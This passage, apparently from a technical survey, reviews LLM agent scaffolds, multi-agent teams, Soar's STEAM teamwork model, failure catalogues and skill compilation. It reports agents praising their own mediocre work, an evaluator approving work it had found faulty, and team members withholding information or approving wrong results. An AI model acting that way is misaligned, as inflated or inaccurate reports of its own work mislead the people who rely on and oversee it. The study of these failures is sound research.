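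An engineer at Anthropic later extended the design to three roles. A planner expands a short request into a full specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it by clicking through it as a user would. The evaluator had to be separate because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. In early runs, the evaluator was also too lenient. It found real faults but approved the work anyway, and the engineer had to revise its instructions several times.

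He tested the design with Claude Opus 4.5 and a one-sentence request for a program that makes simple video games. The planner wrote a specification with 16 features, divided into ten stages. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as finished, with 27 criteria for the third stage alone. The resulting games were playable. A single agent given the same request produced a program that looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls.

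The three-role run cost more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run. The same money would have paid for 20 single-agent attempts, one of which might have worked, or for many more rounds of testing and repair. The engineer also judged the programs himself and reports only one run of each setup for this request. His comparison is a good reason to try a separate evaluator, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the three roles rather than the extra computation.

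The engineer then tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting it back drastically, but he could not match the earlier results, so he began removing one part at a time. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could work for more than two hours without the division into stages. Without the planner, it still attempted too little. The evaluator also remained useful, though only for work at the limit of what the model could do alone. In a four-hour run that cost $124 and produced a program for composing music, the evaluator found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

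Users of OpenAI's Codex rely on files similarly. *The ExecPlan Pattern* (2026), an article on a developer's website, describes a 25-hour session that produced about 30,000 lines of code, guided by four files. The first fixed the goals and the conditions for finishing, the second listed milestones with a command to check each one, the third explained how to work, and the fourth recorded progress and the reasons for decisions. The agent was not supposed to change the file containing the goals, so it could reread the original goals no matter how often the scaffold compacted its context. The milestones could change during the work, so the files separated what the agent was committed to from what it could reconsider.

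OpenAI describes a 12-hour run in which Codex rewrote an existing tool in another programming language and kept its plan file up to date throughout. A rewrite is unusually easy to check because the new program should do exactly what the old one does. These accounts show that agents can work for this long, but they all describe successful runs, and none reports how often similar attempts fail.

### Elaborate or minimal

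The best controlled evidence for elaborate scaffolds comes from ProgramBench, where the agent gets a working program and has to write its own version from scratch. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with mini-SWE-agent and 52.3 with Claude Code. It scored 50.3 with NanoHarness, which they built by adding five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent. File tools alone added 4.6 points, and helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9. Shortening the history lowered the score by 4.9, probably because the agent lost details it needed later.

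The components helped partly by changing how the agent explored. In one task, the agent in mini-SWE-agent tried the original program three times before writing its own, which passed 62 percent of the tests. In NanoHarness, it tried the original 45 times, and its program passed 75 percent. In another task, NanoHarness reduced the number of trials from 133 to 43, and the share of tests passed rose from 25 to 68 percent.

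Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the benefit. Hu and colleagues cut the step limit from the usual 1,000 to 300. With Qwen3.7-Max, mini-SWE-agent made one tool call per step and NanoHarness nearly two, so NanoHarness could do more before it reached the limit. Hu and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and a scaffold may make up for some of what the model loses. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in a smaller Qwen model, its success rate on their hardest tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. The difference was only about five tasks, so it doesn't refute Hu and colleagues' result, but it is a reason to repeat their experiment with reasoning switched on.

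The case for minimal scaffolds is strongest for repairing existing software. Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over the 445 tasks and four models, with a 90 percent interval from 0.9 points favouring mini-SWE-agent to 1.2 favouring Claude Code. They also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which the model was fixed and 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain, while token use nearly doubled. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the largest model solved 69.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified with only a command line and 65.8 percent with the full set of tools, which cost twice as much.

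But a command line alone is not enough for every capable model. With the full tools, Mistral-Medium-3.5 did about as well as that largest model, but its score fell from 68.6 to 45.4 percent without them. On Terminal-Bench, however, it did better with only the command line. How much structure an agent needs therefore depends on the model and the task, and a developer can find out only by testing them together.

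The evidence for minimal scaffolds also comes mostly from repair tasks, which suit them. Repairs tend to be small and usually come with tests, and developers have probably trained their models heavily on similar problems. Writing a large program from a brief request has none of these advantages. Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode on ProgramBench, whereas weaker models had generally gained more on repairs. If that pattern holds, better models will make some parts of a scaffold unnecessary for familiar work and other parts worth adding for larger projects.

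## Teams of agents, from simulated helicopters to LLMs

Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator took turns, so each could start from what the one before it had finished. Agents that work at the same time can't do this, and one of them may learn something that changes what all the others should do. Simulated helicopters built for the same military exercise as TacAir-Soar had this problem in the mid-1990s. Their developers addressed it with a general model of teamwork, written as Soar rules.

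### A helicopter company in Soar

*Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* (Hill, Chen and colleagues, 1997) describes a company of up to eight attack helicopters, each flown by its own Soar program. Another program, the company commander, turned a human officer's orders into a route and a set of firing positions. On a typical mission, the company flew to a holding point, and one or two scouts went ahead to check the area the company would attack from. If the scouts reported that it was safe, the others moved up, fired from behind hills and flew home.

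At first, the developers coordinated the pilots with rules for particular situations. A scout, for example, had a plan for reporting that it had finished scouting. This worked with two or three pilots, but the company grew and military experts began to set harder missions. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, lists nine breakdowns from demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996, including these:

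- The commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off without them.
- One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a long detour around it.
- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company did not conclude that its mission was over.

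The developers began by adding a new rule for each failure. But they couldn't find a failure until it happened, and the new rules were hard to reuse in other tasks.

### Joint goals and the duty to tell

Tambe's alternative, called STEAM, draws on a theory of joint intentions by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. They contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Cars in traffic coordinate by following signs, but the drivers in a convoy are a team because they share a goal. In the theory, a team has a joint goal when three conditions hold:

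1. The members mutually believe that the goal has not been achieved yet. (Each believes it, believes that the others do, and so on.)
2. They mutually know that they all want to achieve it.
3. They mutually believe that, until they all know the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, each member will either keep wanting it or, after privately discovering that it is over, be committed to making this known to the team.

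The last condition prevents a member from quietly dropping the goal. A pilot who learns that the mission is over can stop pursuing it but must tell the others.

The commander flew home alone because, in the original system, each pilot had its own operator for engaging the enemy. The commander's rules ended its operator and selected the return to base. Nothing in those rules represented the engagement as something the whole company was doing, so the commander sent no message and the others stayed where they were.

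With STEAM, the same situation goes as follows:

1. Before the engagement, the leader asks the team to commit to it and the other pilots confirm. "Engage" is now a team operator. Each pilot keeps its own copy of the team state, a record of what the team mutually believes.
2. The commander concludes that the engagement is over. This belief matches a condition for ending the team operator, but it is missing from the team state.
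3. The mismatch gives the commander a new goal, which is to broadcast the belief.
4. The other pilots update their team states, the operator ends for everyone, and the company flies home together.

The case of the crashed scout required another mechanism, because the scout could not report its own crash. STEAM lets a developer specify how a team activity depends on its members' roles. Waiting at the holding point makes sense only if the scouts do their part, so when the other pilots see that the scout is gone, they infer that the activity has become impossible and look for a replacement. There was none, so the company went home instead of waiting forever. In another of the nine cases, the orders had not named a scout, and a different group of helicopters took over the role.

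Constant reporting would flood the radio and could be dangerous near an enemy. A STEAM pilot therefore sends a message only if

chance that the others don't know × cost of the resulting confusion > cost of the message

Suppose a message costs 1 and there is a 5 percent chance that the others have missed an event. If the event is passing a landmark in clear weather and confusion would cost 10, the expected loss from silence is 0.5, so the pilot says nothing. If the event is the sight of an enemy tank and confusion would cost 100, the expected loss is 5 and the pilot reports it. (These numbers are invented. STEAM itself used only low, medium and high values.)

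Tambe compared this with two simpler policies. Pilots that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six pilots the simulation ran slower than real time. Pilots that communicated only when the stakes were high got stuck on the way to the battle position.

In test runs with STEAM, almost all the earlier breakdowns disappeared. All 283 of its rules carried over unchanged to a team of transport helicopters and their escorts, and 110 of them to simulated soccer. This is good evidence that the rules were general, although the tests were the designer's own. STEAM had no way for pilots to argue, and if they disagreed about what to do next, they followed the leader.

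### How LLM teams are arranged

The arrangement of an LLM team determines which agents can message which others. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined whether different arrangements fail in different ways.

| Arrangement | How the work flows | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers | One agent divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results | The orchestrator checks the results badly or by the wrong standard |
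| Pipeline | Each agent passes its result to the next, for example from designer to programmer to tester | Facts from an early stage get lost before a later one |
| Debate or other exchange between equals | Agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds | Agents wait for one another or lose track of their roles |
| Shared blackboard | All agents post messages to a common store and read from it | Later readers misinterpret what earlier messages meant |

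Liu and colleagues mainly analyzed 851 logs of LLM teams at work, 430 of them from teams with a shared message pool, the LLM version of a blackboard. The link between a team's arrangement and its type of failure was far too strong to be chance. But the logs came from different software frameworks, so the teams differed in more than their arrangement. The researchers therefore produced another 408 logs with a single framework, 102 for each arrangement, and found broadly the same pattern. They compared kinds of failure, so their results don't show which arrangement succeeds most often.

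One of the blackboard teams had to build a file-transfer tool. The reviewer posted a request to support interrupted transfers and check for incomplete files. The tester then added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. The tester had access to the request, but nothing in the system made the tester act on it. Hearsay-II, by contrast, alerted each module to the changes that concerned it. A pool of plain text is easier to set up, but each agent has to work out for itself which messages matter.

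An arrangement alone also doesn't determine what an agent should do when it discovers that the shared task is finished or impossible. STEAM's rules covered this, and they would work with any of the four arrangements.

### A catalogue of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, or complete logs of runs, from seven frameworks for building LLM teams. Two of these, MetaGPT and ChatDev, give their agents the roles of people in a software company. Human experts read some of the traces closely, described what had gone wrong and refined their definitions until separate annotators agreed well. (Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) An LLM then used the definitions to label traces on a larger scale. The resulting scheme, called MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. These shares come from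 the October 2025 version of the paper:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disregarding the task's requirements; repeating finished steps; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early; skipping the check; approving a wrong result |

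Several of the helicopters' breakdowns would fit this scheme. The commander withheld information, and the company without ammunition did not recognise when to stop.

The percentages are only a rough guide. The first two groups add up to 76.5 percent here, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) quotes 79 percent for them, and some charts in the October version show other shares. The labels are also uncertain. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the 851 traces from the MAST data, it scored only 0.372 out of 1 for matching the original labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) likewise found that LLM judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when they had the same inputs and definitions.

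A single agent can also repeat finished steps or stop too early. The catalogue covers only teams, so it can't show how many of these failures happened because the agents worked in a team.

Some failures have little to do with either teamwork or reasoning. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented more than 20 published methods to compare them under the same conditions. One of these, AgentVerse, begins by having a model list the team members it wants in a fixed format that software can read. With the small model Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors sometimes kept the team from producing a final answer. These errors caused 53 percent of AgentVerse's failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 57 percent on a set of mathematics problems, but only about a fifth on a set of hard science questions.

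Format can also distort the scoring. With a larger model, AgentVerse scored 79.0 percent on the mathematics problems when an LLM judged its answers, but 25.6 percent when a rule compared strings of text. Huang and colleagues checked samples by hand and found the LLM's judgements much more accurate, so using the text rule would have greatly understated the team's performance.

### Teams against single agents

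A team usually makes more calls to the model than a single agent does, so it may do better just because it does more work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove this advantage by giving the whole team the same total number of steps as a single agent. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, comparing single agents with teams that had an orchestrator, teams of equals that debated, a hybrid of these, and independent agents whose answers the software simply joined.

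The table gives average success rates. The changes are relative, so a rise from 20 to 30 percent would be +50 percent.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with the best team | Lowest change reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, orchestrator | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7%, debate | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, debate | +6% | −11% |
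| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3 percent, which hides these differences. Kim and colleagues looked at individual runs to explain the two extremes. For a question about a company merger, one agent could read the regulatory news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. None needed the others' results before starting, and the orchestrator only had to combine their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in order and examined none of them in depth.

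In the Minecraft task, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The team had one agent look up the recipe, which took only a moment, and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did useful work. The messages between them used part of a fixed budget and added nothing.

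Teams also lose information over longer chains of steps. A single agent has everything it has seen in its context, but a team member knows about the others' work only through their messages, which leave things out. If each step depends on the exact result of the last, an omission can make every later step wrong. The agents could avoid this by waiting for one another and passing on every detail, but they would then be doing a single agent's work with extra messages.

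*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens in this experiment only on average and describe no limit on individual runs. Teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. The extra work may therefore explain part of the teams' gain on financial analysis, but it can't explain their losses on planning. The software repair and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination of model and team, so the smallest differences there could easily be due to chance.

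Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents generally stops helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but debate still helped slightly with the office tasks, where single agents already solved 63 percent. The statistical model behind the estimate also explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. It was better at predicting which arrangement of agents would work best, and was right in 87 percent of the test cases.

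The study reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often tasks failed. Teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Other comparisons also found small differences on most tasks. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025), the team and the single agent either both succeeded or both failed on about 80 percent of the examples. One agent could do the easy tasks alone, and when a task was too hard, the agent with the most difficult part usually failed, so the team did too. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets under five arrangements. Even though they did not hold total computation equal, no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after they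 corrected for multiple comparisons.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that larger teams also used more tokens in total when building applications, although use per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

### When a debate settles on the wrong answer

STEAM kept teammates' beliefs consistent, but teammates can agree and still be wrong. This was less of a problem for the simulated helicopter pilots, who could often see whether the company had reached a landmark or met a tank. LLM agents debating a medical question may only be able to check their answers against one another's.

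*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer with 500 that ended correctly. Even among the successful debates, 91 percent contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35 percent. But the agents agreed too early in 71 percent of the failed debates and only 20 percent of the successful ones. They continued to misunderstand the question after being corrected in 60 percent of the failures and 8 percent of the successes.

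This contrast is partly true by definition, since a group that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct itself. The timing of the failures is more informative, as many appeared in the second round, just after the agents first read one another's answers.

Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a minority that was right. Letting the agents look up evidence helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that required combining several facts.

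These debates used fairly small open-weight models, so stronger models may fail less often. But agents running on the same model are likely to share its blind spots, and a vote among them can't correct a mistake they all make.

### Whether better models will be enough

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove the failures in their catalogue, because many come from how people design the team. Later evidence supports this for some kinds of failure but not others.

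Better models reduce format errors. In the MASLab experiments, AgentVerse did unusually badly on the general-knowledge test with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, but not with larger models from the same family. Failures to check results properly have been more persistent, though their frequency also depends on the model. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to agents running on three later models. With Gemini 3 Flash, 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones contained an incorrect check. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 percent.

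Better models can also make the team unnecessary. If one agent can do a job reliably, its developer can avoid coordination problems by not dividing the work. Kim and colleagues' 45 percent rule suggests this, but the newest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Current models will have passed 45 percent on many more tasks. They may also be better at dividing work and writing messages, which would help teams, so the threshold may no longer hold.

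The claim is strongest where one agent lacks information that another has. A more capable pilot at the holding point might have radioed the scout to ask why it was taking so long. But if the scout had found the position unsafe and nothing required it to report this, the waiting pilot could only guess. An agent with a better model is more likely to ask questions and volunteer what it knows, but the system's design determines whether the message can reach the agent that needs it.

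To measure how much of the problem remains, researchers would have to run the same teams on the same tasks with an older and a newer model. The same judges would have to label both sets of traces without knowing which model produced them. Researchers would also need to run single agents on those tasks, because a failure that disappears when one agent does all the work comes from using a team rather than from a limit of the model.

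## Which integration problems recur and why

Six problems recur, from the Hearsay-II speech project to today's teams of LLM agents. For example, agents that agree too early on a wrong answer have much the same problem Hearsay-II had in January 1976, when inaccurate ratings at one level triggered useless work at the next.

| Problem | Older systems | LLM agents | Status, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
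| Shared representation | Hearsay-II's blackboard; Shakey's world model; the plan and goal graph; STEAM's team state | Text that every agent can read | Eased: nobody has to design a notation, but a reader can still misinterpret or ignore a message |
| Arbitration | Hearsay-II's scheduler; preferences in Soar and utilities in ACT-R; Stanley's lowest-speed rule | One model chooses the next step; teams vote or follow an orchestrator | Eased in one agent, unchanged in a team: a vote can overrule the member who is right |
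| Confidence passed between modules | Hearsay-II's ratings; CALO's consistency engine | Answers in a debate; a robot's report of success | Unchanged: text carries no reliable rating |
| Supply of knowledge | HARPY's grammar; TacAir-Soar's 4,500 rules | Training text, plus retrieved notes | Solved for most general knowledge, unchanged for facts about one user or one kitchen |
| Consistent learning | CALO's many learning modules | Weights, notes and stored skills that change separately | New in form: nobody can edit one fact in the weights, and a summary can outlive its source |
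| Testing the whole | Stanley's miles between failures; CALO's yearly test | Software tests for coding agents | Eased for code, unchanged where no program can check the result |

LLMs have helped most with the range of information components can express and the knowledge they can draw on, and least with checking one component's output in another, because a clear sentence reads the same whether or not the evidence for it is good.

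*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) traces part of this difficulty to control. Research it reviews found that an LLM's stated confidence correlates with whether it is right. But a test of sixteen models from eight laboratories suggests that models can have such signals and still not use them when choosing what to do. The scaffold would then have to act on the signal, for example by running a second check when confidence is low. Soar registers an impasse whenever its preferences don't settle a choice, in any domain, but most scaffolds have no equivalent mechanism.

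Upreti and colleagues also explain that testing remains hard because a score for the whole task doesn't show which part failed. They propose disturbing one thing at a time, such as planting a fact that contradicts a later one, or corrupting a tool's output to see whether the agent changes its plan. They expect agents with equal scores to differ on these tests and to fail differently in use, but they have not yet run the experiment.

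### Why the older systems stayed narrow

Only a few of the 84 cognitive architectures that Kotseruba and Tsotsos surveyed, including Soar and ACT-R, explicitly pursue general intelligence. Others serve one purpose, such as ARDIS, which inspects surfaces, and MusiCog, which works with music. The three main explanations for why the architectures that pursued general intelligence did not achieve it are too little knowledge, the wrong structure, and too little learning and computation.

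Something close to an experiment supports the knowledge explanation. When Kirk and colleagues let an LLM supply goals to a Soar agent, the same architecture could tidy a kitchen without anyone writing rules for where each object belongs. The test covered one simulated robot and three tasks, so it shows that knowledge was a bottleneck but not that it was the only one. The Autonomous Land Vehicle, for example, had a digital map but still moved very slowly because it could not process images fast enough. If missing knowledge was the main problem, LLM agents should be broadly capable where their training text is broad and should fail on local facts, which is roughly how they behave.

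If the structure was wrong, rearranging the same knowledge should have made a large difference. But Hearsay-II improved greatly in 1976 when its team replaced the modules and kept the framework. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that most architectures begun after 2000 are hybrids of symbolic and brain-inspired designs, and combining the two did not produce breadth either. Structure clearly mattered in some cases, such as Pilot's Associate, which gave conflicting advice until it had a shared set of goals. But if structure explained the recurring problems, giving LLM agents the functions they lack from older architectures should bring large gains on many tasks, and experiments so far have found smaller ones.

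### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for the third explanation comes from Richard Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, which makes human knowledge look like the only way to improve a system. His argument then has four premises:

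1. Researchers have repeatedly given AI systems knowledge that people had already worked out.
2. Built-in knowledge always brings quick gains, which its designers enjoy.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau and even holds back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering knowledge, because the world is too complicated for anyone to write down its contents.

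The first premise describes HARPY and TacAir-Soar well. "Always" in the second is too strong, as the first complete Hearsay-II shows, but built-in knowledge did usually help. The third premise claims that building in knowledge leads to a plateau and holds back progress. The evidence for a plateau is good, since rules for air combat were no use elsewhere and every new field needed its own rules. The claim that this work held back progress is much harder to support, because nobody can rerun history with the researchers doing something else. LLMs are the strongest evidence for the fourth premise, and they came into wide use only after Sutton wrote.

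Sutton's example of DARPA's speech competition in the 1970s supports his argument less than it appears to. He describes it as a victory for statistical methods that did much more computation than their rivals, but HARPY won in 1976 with a handwritten grammar and the least computation of the four finalists. Statistical methods took over only in the following decade.

Soar also complicates the argument, because it had both search (in its substates) and learning. But its learning mechanism, chunking, mostly made existing knowledge faster to use. Soar couldn't turn a library of text into rules, so extra computation would have given it little new knowledge. The important difference seems to be learning from large amounts of data. That makes the third explanation partly a version of the first, since the older systems lacked knowledge because people had to supply it by hand.

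### Replies to Sutton

A week later, Rodney Brooks, who had designed the subsumption architecture for robots, replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human effort had moved elsewhere. People designed image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. They also built in knowledge by choosing the training examples and writing the labels. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost, including the electricity. A self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts at the time, compared with about 20 for a human brain.

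Brooks's claim that most learning problems needed a person to design a particular network has aged badly, since one LLM can now translate, write programs and plan a robot's tasks. His point about cost has held up better, because only organisations with very large budgets can train the strongest models. That cost limits who can use Sutton's approach, but it doesn't show that another approach would produce more capable systems.

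Kotseruba and Tsotsos raised a different objection when they left deep learning out of their survey. They acknowledged that some deep learning models showed cognitive abilities in limited domains, but said they did not amount to a unified model of intelligence. That description was fair in 2016 but is hard to defend today, when a single model covers so many domains, although a scaffolded LLM still isn't a theory of how the mind works.

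A defender of Soar could give a better reply by accepting Sutton's objection to building in the *contents* of minds, such as ideas about space or objects. Newell's programme separated architecture from content, so the defender could still want a fixed decision cycle and a few kinds of memory. The remaining disagreement is about which parts count as general methods.

If Sutton is right, scaffolding that makes up for an LLM's lack of skill should lose value as models improve. Much of it has, including SWE-agent's special commands and Anthropic's context resets. Logs, sandboxes and permission checks have lasted because they serve other purposes.

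### Agreement among architectures

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", now called the Common Model of Cognition. It summarises what Soar and ACT-R have in common with Sigma, a newer architecture based on probabilistic networks. In the model, working memory connects perception and movement with two long-term memories, one for facts and one for skills. The skill memory selects one action about every 50 milliseconds, and complex behaviour builds up over many of these cycles. Learning happens gradually as a by-product of acting.

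Wray and colleagues see such convergence as a tentative sign that the field is identifying the components general intelligence needs. But the three architectures are closely related. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) traces Soar to the work of Newell and Simon from the 1950s to the mid-1970s. ACT-R is built around production rules, which Newell had brought into psychology. Laird and Rosenbloom were the two students who began Soar with Newell, Rosenbloom later developed Sigma, and Lebiere is a long-standing developer of ACT-R. Agreement among these architectures is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated ones would be. All three also draw on human psychology, so some shared features, most obviously the 50-millisecond cycle, may reflect how people think rather than what general intelligence requires.

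The agreement may also be shallower than it looks in a diagram. Bello and Bringsjord point out in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* that an ACT-R buffer holds one item while Soar's working memory has no fixed limit, and that ACT-R has no equivalent of Soar's substates. They ask for proofs that the architectures' notations are equivalent, starting with simple facts such as n × 1 = n. That is a demanding standard for an engineering field, but the differences they list are real. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) adds that, unlike the standard model in physics, the standard model of the mind has no obvious symmetry laws to generate predictions and no agreed level of detail.

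Agreement between people who had not copied one another would be better evidence. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight frameworks for building agents and 42 specialised modern systems, recording whether each match had a documented source. They found that LLM agents had acquired many of the older mechanisms, including failure recovery and adaptive memory, often with no documented link to the older work. This gives some support to the view that agents need these functions, but it doesn't prove it. A missing citation doesn't show that an idea arose independently, and a second person had not yet checked Fan and Lan's classifications.

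LLMs are evidence against the Common Model's separation of memory for facts from memory for skills. They can do a wide range of tasks with both mixed together in one set of weights, so breadth evidently doesn't require separate memories. Developers still add separate memory stores to the scaffold, mainly so an agent can carry information between sessions.

### Commitment without better answers

Wray and colleagues predicted in 2025 that LLM agents would benefit from explicit commitment, reconsideration and knowledge compilation. Commitment and reconsideration are part of a pattern they find in Soar and in belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures, which build an agent around its beliefs, goals and adopted plans. In this pattern, the agent generates candidates, commits to one, and later keeps it, drops it or makes it a candidate again.

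The stored plans in coding scaffolds are a weak kind of commitment, and they raised the success rate of a small model but not of the best ones. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested commitment more directly by running a ReAct agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required research. At the third step, the agent received an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy or, for comparison, neutral text of the same length or no added text.

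| Added at step 3 | Variation in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction to commit made the agent 28 percent less variable than the neutral text did. Compared with the ordinary agent, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and accuracy did not improve. An agent can also settle on a wrong answer, as this one did on 21 of the 94 questions in the main analysis, where it was nearly always wrong but mostly gave the same answer. The test used one older model, Llama-3.1-70B, and an instruction in a prompt is much weaker than Soar's selection of an operator. Still, the result is a reason to expect little from commitment unless something checks what the agent commits to.

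### Undoing a conclusion

Soar withdraws outdated conclusions with a truth maintenance system, a 1970s technique that records the reasons for each belief. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for LLM agents that research a question and write a report. A graph links sources to evidence, evidence to claims, and claims to the plans and draft passages that depend on them.

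Before the agent accepts a conclusion, an LLM estimates how far accepting it would narrow the alternatives, how much contrary information it would suppress, and how much work it would take to undo. The system averages these three numbers to measure irreversibility, then multiplies the average by the chance that later research would miss a contradiction. In one mode, it blocks the conclusion if the product is 0.35 or more. With an average of 0.7, for example, the agent may go ahead if later steps have an 80 percent chance of exposing a mistake (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14), but has to keep looking if they have only a 20 percent chance (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56).

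When strong contrary evidence arrives, the system withdraws the conclusion and marks whatever depended on it as out of date, but keeps findings that have other support. In the earlier example of a taxi booked because rain was forecast, a new forecast would remove the reason for the taxi and leave the walk in place.

With GPT-4o, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7 to 13.1 percent. When the agent started from the least plausible of five hypotheses, that share fell from 46.4 to 20.2 percent. Across four models and two benchmarks, recall of the expected findings rose by 3.6 percentage points and precision by 3.1 points. Runs took 14 percent longer.

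The agents made far fewer bad commitments, but their reports improved only slightly. Abaskohi and colleagues chose the best of a few settings they tried, which may make the results look better than they are, and they did not directly check the LLM's estimates of reversibility. Their system reconsiders its conclusions but not the user's goals. Fan and Lan, whose review closed in July 2026, found no system that combined lasting intentions, reconsideration and the authority to change method mid-task. *DeepRewind*, which came two months later, fills part of that gap.

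### Compiled skills and a new utility problem

Knowledge compilation has advanced furthest. Many agents now use skills, which are folders of written instructions and supporting files for a recurring job. The agent normally reads and interprets the instructions each time it does the job. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM turn the instructions into programs in advance in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* When the LLM had only the instructions and the request, compiling a skill and running the program once used more tokens than using the skill normally on 58 of 84 tasks, partly because the LLM guessed wrong about details it could learn only by doing the job.

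Their SkillCache method therefore does the job once first:

1. The agent completes the task normally, and the scaffold records every tool call and result.
2. An LLM turns the mechanical steps into programs and leaves the judgements as written instructions. For the coat question, a program could look up the city and its weather, while the model still decided about the coat.
3. Ordinary code replays the programs in a fresh sandbox and sends any failures back for repair.
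4. Next time, the programs run by themselves, and the model takes over only for a judgement, a missing input or a failed program.

Reusing a compiled skill when the same request recurred saved 81 percent of the tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74 percent with Claude Opus 4.8, at about the same level of success. The savings made up for the tokens spent on compiling after one or two reuses. The compiled skills also raised the scores of three weaker open-weight models by 12 to 25 percentage points. Chunking derives a rule from the reasoning that produced a result, while Ni and colleagues rely on an LLM to write the programs and on a replay to catch mistakes. A replay can more easily catch a program that crashes than one that gives a plausible wrong answer on a new request.

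Compilation doesn't always save computation. In *SIGIL* (2026), which also compiles skills, three models used 21 to 45 percent fewer tokens, but the small Llama-3.1-8B used more than twice as many. It had been stopping before the end of the uncompiled procedure, and the compiled version made it finish.

The quality of the original skill matters too, because an agent that compiles its own flawed methods will repeat them with less computation. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, cites a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised success rates by 16.2 points on average, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3.

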